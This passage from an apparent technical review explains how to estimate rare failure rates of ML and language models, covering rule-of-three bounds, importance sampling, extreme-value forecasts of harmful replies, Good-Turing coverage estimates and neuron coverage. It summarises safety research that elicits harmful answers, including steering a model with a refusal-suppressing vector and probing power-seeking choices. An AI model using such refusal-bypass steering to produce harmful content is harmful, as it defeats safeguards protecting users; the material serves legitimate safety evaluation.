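For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, the rule of three, in 1983.

| Items, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

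The bound is one-sided because a rate cannot fall below zero. Software that reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval leaves 2.5% in each tail and gives a higher upper limit (0.71% for 520 items), so researchers should state which version they used.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of trials without a failure needed to exclude a given rate. Excluding 1% at 95% confidence takes ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.07 trials, rounded up to 299. Excluding 0.1% takes 2,995 trials at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. If one failure is allowed, excluding 1% at 95% confidence takes 473 trials instead of 299. The tester should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance, because someone who extends the test after each failure until the bound looks acceptable will pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

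A test with no failures is weaker evidence when its items are related, because a model with faults is then more likely to pass them all. If 520 items came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 153, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Both the bound and the measured rate apply only to inputs from the same source as the test items.

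### How much a clean result should change a belief

The 0.57% bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. That probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. Kaur separates the two by comparing two hypotheses, that the model fails at some unacceptable rate *p* and that it fails at half that rate. A clean test of *n* independent items multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

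Λ = ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

A value near 1 means the test provides almost no evidence. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 items, assuming the tester initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
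| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49.4% | 66.1% |

A model with a failure rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 items, so a test with no failures is strong evidence against that rate. A model with a rate of 0.01% would pass all 520 items 95% of the time, and one with half that rate would pass them 97% of the time. A pass therefore changes the tester's belief about which of these two lower rates is correct by less than one percentage point.

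Kaur concludes that, for a 520-item test, a result with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure when the rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below it. However, when five failures are expected, a single failure also favors the lower rate, as the first row shows. At low rates, the two results point in opposite directions, and the failure is far more informative. The threshold is proportional to 1/*n*, so a test ten times as large remains informative at rates about ten times lower.

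The number of clean items needed depends on the starting odds and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving a bad model is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one. Approval then makes sense only if the odds of the higher rate are at most 1 to 100. By Kaur's formula, a tester who starts from even odds needs 915 clean items if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A tester with good reason to put the starting odds at 1 to 9 would need only 478 clean items for the 1% rate.

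The results also depend on which hypotheses are compared, because a rate is hard to distinguish from half that rate. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate were a model that never fails, 520 clean items would reduce the odds of the 1% rate by a factor of about 186, compared with 14 in Kaur's comparison. At a rate of 0.01%, however, even the comparison with a model that never fails reduces the odds by only 5%, so a clean test of this size is weak evidence against rare failures with either alternative.

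The argument assumes that trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. If test items are related, a test with no failures is less informative than the table suggests. A stricter scoring rule can make the test more informative because it may count minor faults that occur often enough to measure, but the test then measures the rate of a different event.

### Failure rates too low to show by testing

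Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. The usual requirement for the most critical systems on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this demand is not absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

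Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see a failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

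Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found and repaired so far. Butler and Finelli applied these models to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

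Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so earlier clean results cannot simply carry over to the repaired program. The tester has to run it for a long time without failure to be confident that the repair did no harm.

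Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Machine learning models are often similar, because a tester can run many copies at once and far faster than users send requests. But a person or program must also judge whether each answer is right. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, a tester would need about 3 billion clean items with correct labels and a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. Deliberately sampling failure-prone inputs can reduce the number of items needed, but it requires further assumptions.

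Redundancy can justify a claim of a very low failure rate only if the systems' failures are unrelated. In that case, two systems that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot confirm this independence at very low failure rates, because that would take the same impossible amount of testing. The failures that language models shared in Humanity's First Exam are a concrete reason to doubt it.

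The remaining option is to bring in other evidence, such as experience with similar systems or an analysis of the design. To see how much this evidence would have to contribute, suppose the tester starts a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean items, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), almost the same as without a prior. The probability that the next *n* items will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), so a model that has passed 520 items has only about an even chance of passing another 520 without a failure.

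Prior evidence worth 2,000 clean items would lower the bound after the 520-item test from 0.57% to 0.12%, a substantial improvement if the tester can justify giving the evidence that much weight. For a rate of one in a billion, however, the prior evidence would have to be worth almost 3 billion clean items, and the test would add practically nothing. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude that, for software in general, combining test results with other evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but nowhere near one failure in a billion hours.

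None of this rules out measuring more modest rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore warns that industry standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

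## Can failures too rare to appear in the test set be estimated?

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million random trials. For a small rate *p* and *n* trials, the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of a tenth therefore requires about 100 failures, and a 95% margin of a tenth would require almost four times as many. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Even at that higher rate, 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

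A test set too small to reveal any failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the rate, researchers either oversample the kinds of inputs that fail more often and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from inputs on which the model came close to failing.

### Importance sampling

Reweighting corrects a test set whose mix of inputs happens to differ from real use. In importance sampling, the tester changes the mix on purpose to see more failures, and then reweights each failure. In the notation used earlier, *I*(*x*) marks a failure, and *Op*(*x*) and *T*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* in real use and in the test. The failure rate in use is

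λ = Σ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) = Σ *I*(*x*) [*Op*(*x*)/*T*(*x*)] *T*(*x*)

The last expression is the average of *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*)/*T*(*x*) over inputs drawn from *T*, so the tester can estimate it from *n* such inputs:

λ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *Op*(*xᵢ*)/*T*(*xᵢ*)

Each failure counts as *Op*/*T* instead of 1, where *Op* is the probability that users send the input and *T* is the probability that the test draws it. If the test draws an input ten times as often as users send it, a failure on that input counts as 0.1.

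Suppose that 1% of users' photographs show night scenes, and that a classifier fails on 1% of those and on no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random test of 10,000 photographs would contain about one failure. With importance sampling, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 9,000 night photographs and 1,000 day photographs.
2. Give each night photograph the weight 0.01/0.9 = 1/90.
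3. Run the classifier, which fails on about 90 of the night photographs.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of photographs: (90 × 1/90)/10,000 = 1 in 10,000.

With about 90 failures, the relative standard error is roughly 10%. A random test would need about 900,000 photographs to be as precise.

The weights can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose the classifier also fails on 1 in 10,000 day photographs, which brings the true rate to about 2 in 10,000. The test has only 1,000 day photographs, so about 90% of such tests would contain no daytime failure and give an estimate near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the rest, a single daytime failure has a weight of 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 and raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, even though almost no single test gives it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026),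 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures.

The ideal test would draw only failing inputs, each in proportion to its frequency in use. Every trial would then fail with a weight of exactly λ, the failure rate, so one trial would be enough to determine it. Building that test requires already knowing λ, so practical methods approximate the test using failures already found.

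### Arithmetic problems with known probabilities

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to school arithmetic. ("Five nines" is 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.) They turned nine word problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and treated every version as equally likely. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took the majority vote of several attempts as a model's answer and counted ties as failures.

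The failures clustered on a few values. One template is a question about how many of a juggler's balls are blue. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions, which appears in only about 3% of the versions. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio's term for cups of water was 1, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

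To find such values automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. It starts by sampling versions at random and keeping those on which the model fails. For each variable, it calculates each value's weighted share of the failures and moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares. After ten rounds, it mixes some of the original random sampling back in, which limits the damage from under-coverage. If the mixture is 10% random, the test draws every version at least a tenth as often as random sampling would, so no failure can have a weight above 10.

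The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with 16 votes per answer. With eight votes the saving on that template was about threefold, and with four it almost disappeared. Qwen's largest saving was about 17-fold, and gpt-oss-20b's was about 7-fold. On another template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, the method saved almost nothing. Voting helps because it removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, which are easier to target. But the resulting failure rate is for the voted answer, and a user who asks once would see more failures. Kim and colleagues calculated each saving from the best combination of settings they tried, so a tester choosing settings in advance would probably save less.

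Despite its title, the study did not measure a five-nines failure rate, which is 1 in 100,000. The lowest nonzero rate was about 1.7 in 10,000, 17 times as high. The researchers did not calculate savings where a model had no failures. The results show that the method can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed 2.5 times in 10,000 and Qwen failed 6.1 times.

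The method works here because the researchers wrote the templates and made all versions equally likely, so they could generate every input and knew its probability. Nobody knows how likely a chatbot's users are to send a particular message, so real messages can't be weighted in the same way. Even for arithmetic, the estimate applies to an equal mix of template versions, not to the problems that pupils ask about.

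The search also has to find some failures, because without one the sampling probabilities never change. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 random versions have only about a 10% chance of containing any failure. Larger rounds solve this, but the number of tests then approaches what random testing would need.

### When the search finds no failing input

Wu and Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave random inputs to small language models that always choose the highest-scoring next token, and tried to estimate how often the models would output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

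"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce a given rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, gives an example in which it would fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. Importance sampling would have to find inputs that produce a given number, which is practically impossible, but the number's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

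Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest tokens' probabilities as zero because its search found no input that produced them. The best activation method from the earlier study avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

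Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into more likely steps. It starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten passes each of six steps, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, though the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. The estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution did not fit the model's extreme values. The older activation method scored better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it tended to overestimate.

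### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test can contain information about failures even if none occur. A language model that answers two queries safely may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering the first harmfully and a 1 in a billion chance for the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set of queries.

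The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption makes its logarithm nearly a straight line at high scores:

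log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in *n*. The line implies that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. If the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Small probabilities also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful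 answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for hazardous information that models should refuse to give. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a distribution to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

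The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overstate the risk. They were more accurate on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the model chooses between two answers. The average error on those questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

In most of the experiments on hazardous information, the elicitation probability was the chance of one fixed harmful reply, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. Other harmful replies did not count. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that the line could extend to billions of queries but did not test this.

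### Why the forecast can be too low

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction would be wrong if a colder layer began just below the deepest measurement.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that forecasts of failures too rare to appear in the test set are typically too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model often fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) develops the same analysis by splitting the forecast error into parts.

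Part of the error comes from noise. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches, but on average, on a logarithmic scale, the true rate is closer to 1 in 1,800. The line therefore rises too steeply, and its forecasts tend to be too high. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the true scores climb faster than the line and too high if they level off.

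The last part appears when the test misses an entire kind of input. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test would then all come from ordinary prompts and provide no information about the dangerous ones.

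The bias toward high forecasts is not a dependable safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a line through the highest scores in a small test predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. The training sets included the rare kind of prompt that the small tests usually missed, so the result does not show that the training would help with a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

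### Rare outputs from a single input

The rare failures discussed so far mostly come from unusual inputs, on which the model may fail every time. A language model that samples its tokens can also fail rarely on an ordinary input, when it samples an unusual answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

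To estimate these probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its internal values a vector that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. These weights are known exactly because they come from the two models' token probabilities. The tester doesn't need to estimate what users will send, but does need access to the model's parameters.

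This matched the results of random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The direct checks used 10,000 answers per request, so they could not confirm estimates much smaller than 1 in 10,000, some of which were below 1 in a billion.

An estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar requests. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in the riskiest rewording.

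Several later methods estimate even rarer failures. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, with a penalty that keeps the importance weights from becoming too uneven. In tests on whether particular tokens appeared in a text, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even with training included. The tests used small models and events with known probabilities, which makes the accuracy easier to trust but doesn't show how well the method works on complex failures.

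Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause it partway through many answers and group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. They copy the promising ones, divide each one's weight among its copies, and drop some of the others. If an unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes five copies, each copy has a weight of 1/500. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

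A developer who has just trained a model to stop making a mistake has another way to estimate how often it still occurs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then shift them in the opposite direction until the mistake becomes common. They measure the failure rate with the shifted probabilities and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Estimation used up to about 1,000 labeled answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

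Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. This was more accurate when the mistake had a single form, but was sometimes far off when it had several. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a similar kind of extrapolation, shows how an estimate can miss a second form. Suppose a model sometimes calls a user a "numbskull" and sometimes a "buffoon", and the altered model makes only "numbskull" more common. Extrapolating from the altered model then gives the rate of "numbskull" and leaves out "buffoon", even if the original model says "buffoon" more often.

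### What each method assumes about the unseen cases

| Method | What the tester needs | What must be true of cases nobody sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Inputs drawn from real use | Nothing more, but rare failures take millions of trials |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The probability of each input in use, and some failures | No large share of failures lies where the test rarely looked |
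| Activation extrapolation | The model's internal values | The fitted distribution still holds for extreme values |
| Extrapolation from the highest scores | An elicitation probability for each query | Riskier queries continue the line through the highest scores |
| Importance sampling over outputs | Token probabilities from the original and altered models | The altered model produces every common form of the failure |

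Importance sampling is the better choice when the tester can generate the inputs and calculate their probabilities, because it counts real failures and gives the developer examples to study. For queries from the public, extrapolation may be the only practical option, but its forecasts so far support using it only for rough order-of-magnitude estimates, not as proof that a risk is below some limit.

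Angell and colleagues combined the methods, using their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. The forecasts were close. But both groups were random samples of rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the experiment did not test what happens when a new kind of request appears in deployment.

A moderate random sample can reveal a large error in an estimated failure rate with far fewer test items than a full measurement needs. If a method estimates the rate at 1 in 100,000, a random test of 300,000 items should contain about three failures. Ten or more would occur only about 0.1% of the time if the estimate were right, so a tester who saw that many should conclude that the method had missed a substantial source of failures.

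## How does test coverage limit what a failure rate shows?

A failure rate applies only to the kinds of input that the test could have included. Suppose a voting assistant answers in English and Spanish, but the test contains only English questions, which make up 95% of real use. The failure rate in use is

λ = *w* λ_tested + (1 − *w*) λ_untested

where *w* is the share of use that the test represents, here 0.95. If the assistant answers 1,000 randomly chosen English questions without a failure, the rule of three puts λ_tested below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The test contains no information about Spanish, so λ_untested could be as high as 100%. The overall rate could therefore reach 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.3%.

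More testing of the same kind would barely lower the bound. It would still be 5.03% after 10,000 English questions without a failure. To bring it below 1% with the original 1,000 questions, the tester would have to reduce the untested share from 5% to about 0.7%.

An assistant that fails on every Spanish question is an extreme case, and a tester may have good reason to assume a lower failure rate. If the rate for Spanish questions is at most ten times the 0.3% bound for English, the overall bound drops to about 0.4%. But that assumption has to come from outside the test, so the tester should state it next to the result.

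The split into tested and untested use matters only when some inputs could not have been selected, which is usually the case when people write or collect a test set in advance. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of all real use, the 0.3% bound would apply to the overall failure rate, even if the sample happened to contain no Spanish questions.

### Estimating the share of use that nobody has seen

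A tester cannot count the kinds of request that have not yet appeared in a log, but can estimate their combined share of requests with the Good-Turing estimate. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, defines it as the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a random sample, divided by the sample size.

Suppose the tester sorts 2,000 logged requests into types by state, topic and language, and 60 of the types appear only once. The estimated share of future requests that belong to types missing from the log is then 60/2,000, or about 3%.

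Hsu explains the estimate as a form of leave-one-out testing, which removes each request from the log in turn and checks whether its type appears among the other 1,999. The type is missing only for the 60 singletons, so 3% of the requests would have been new to a log of all the others. The next request is compared with a log of almost the same size, so 3% is also an estimate of its chance of being new. The estimate is slightly too high on average because each check uses a log one request shorter, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the average excess is at most 1/*n*, or 0.05 percentage points here.

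The estimate from a single log can be off by much more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, which for 2,000 requests corresponds to a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points. A guarantee for an individual log is looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a formula from McAllester and Ortiz that gives the estimate from 2,000 requests at least a 95% chance of being within 11.4 points of the true share. With 100,000 requests, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points.

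The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. It approaches 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own type, because nearly all requests are then singletons, and it is close to zero if types are distinguished only by language. A sensible definition groups requests that the tester expects the system to handle alike. Repeats also distort the estimate, because an unusual question that the same user sends twice no longer counts as a singleton, which lowers the result.

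*STADS* (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of altered files and feeds them to software to try to make it crash. In one example, a fuzzer sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library in twelve hours without a crash. The inputs took 447 paths through the code only once each, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the estimated chance of one could be no higher. Twelve hours later, the estimate had dropped to 8 in 10 million. These figures hold only for inputs this fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like the images users open.

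In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) replace the fuzzer with people who try out software before its release. They treat each defect as a type and use the share of reports about defects seen only once to estimate the chance of meeting an unknown one. This estimate weights defects by how many people run into them, so one defect on a sign-in screen can matter more than ten in an obscure menu.

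Despite the paper's title, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true share in 47% of the simulated samples. A developer making a release decision from one sample should therefore add a margin to the estimate.

The paper also argues that defects hidden behind other defects need no separate treatment, since no more users can reach them than reach the defect that hides them. This holds only for the current version. If a sign-in defect stops 10% of users, many people report it, so it is not a singleton. Once the developers fix it, those users enter code that no tester has reached, and the old estimate does not include any defects they find there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas accept that each estimate is a snapshot, so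 the developers need new reports after a repair.

### Checklists and pairs of conditions

Before release, there may be no log to sample, so the tester has only the stated scope to work from. Testers commonly list the conditions within that scope and test each one. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, follows this approach. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and aims to make the unknown, hazardous group as small as possible. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may be too expensive. If hazards include many very rare conditions, a developer could fix every known hazard and still not have found enough of the others.

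A complete checklist guarantees only one test item for each listed condition. If the model passes that item, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate under that condition is below 95%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the model must pass 299 out of 299 items per condition, or 5,980 items for a list of 20 conditions.

Some failures occur only when certain conditions coincide, and the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Pairwise coverage is a compromise in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests can cover all the pairs.

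| Test | Light | Weather | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Curve |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Curve |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Straight |

Test 4 will expose a vehicle that always fails at night in the rain. A vehicle that fails only on curves at night in the rain will pass all four tests, and test 4 has only an even chance of exposing one that fails on half of rainy nights. The tests are therefore guaranteed to expose only failures that happen every time two particular values occur together.

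Coverage also depends on which values the tester lists. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for a model that finds railway tracks in images. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score for matching the true outlines fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. They also note that one image is enough to count a combination as covered.

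*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even 100% coverage of a set of scenarios leaves an autonomous vehicle's probability of crashing unknown. Coverage shows which parts of the input space the tests reached, but not how often the vehicle will encounter the other parts or fail there. For continuous conditions such as speed, coverage also depends on an arbitrary choice, because the tester has to divide them into ranges before counting anything.

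### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This is little help with a neural network, which runs nearly the same lines for every input while the outputs of its neurons, the small units that each compute a number, change. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The uncovered neurons suggested that the tests had missed some of the networks' behavior, and a tool could try to generate inputs that activated them.

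*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two later, finer measures of coverage. DeepGauge divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Surprise adequacy scores how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. The paper found little connection between such coverage and robustness.

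*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Natural inputs occupy very little of the finely divided space over which coverage is measured, whereas adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) occur throughout it. Tools that raised coverage were also searching for adversarial examples, so that search probably found the failures that researchers had credited to high coverage.

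Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that increasing neuron coverage could make a test suite worse. The suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and produced predictions more skewed toward certain classes.

Sahu and Carlan's other case study shows how hard it is to interpret failures on such inputs. They generated images to produce combinations of neuron activity that were missing from a traffic-sign test set. The model missed 3.3% of stop signs in the original images and 98.3% in the generated ones. That could be a serious weakness, or the generated images may no longer have resembled anything a car's camera would record.

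Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by changing what it counts. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) focus on the parts of a network that contribute most to its decisions, so that unimportant neurons do not inflate the score. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that measures tied to a network's structure provide more assurance when combined with measures independent of that structure.

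In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which drops the thresholds and measures how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains both original tests.

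Yuan and colleagues addressed this by updating the score only when it rises, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the suite scores 100 if the outputs of ±10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot say what percentage of the testing is done. The older threshold measures avoid these problems because a neuron stays covered once it has exceeded its threshold.

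Testers who have run out of ideas can still use neuron coverage to find inputs to try, and its defenders' versions may work better for this than the original. But none of these measures accounts for how often users send an input, so raising neuron coverage does not reduce the untested share 1 − *w*.

### Failures that appear only in combination

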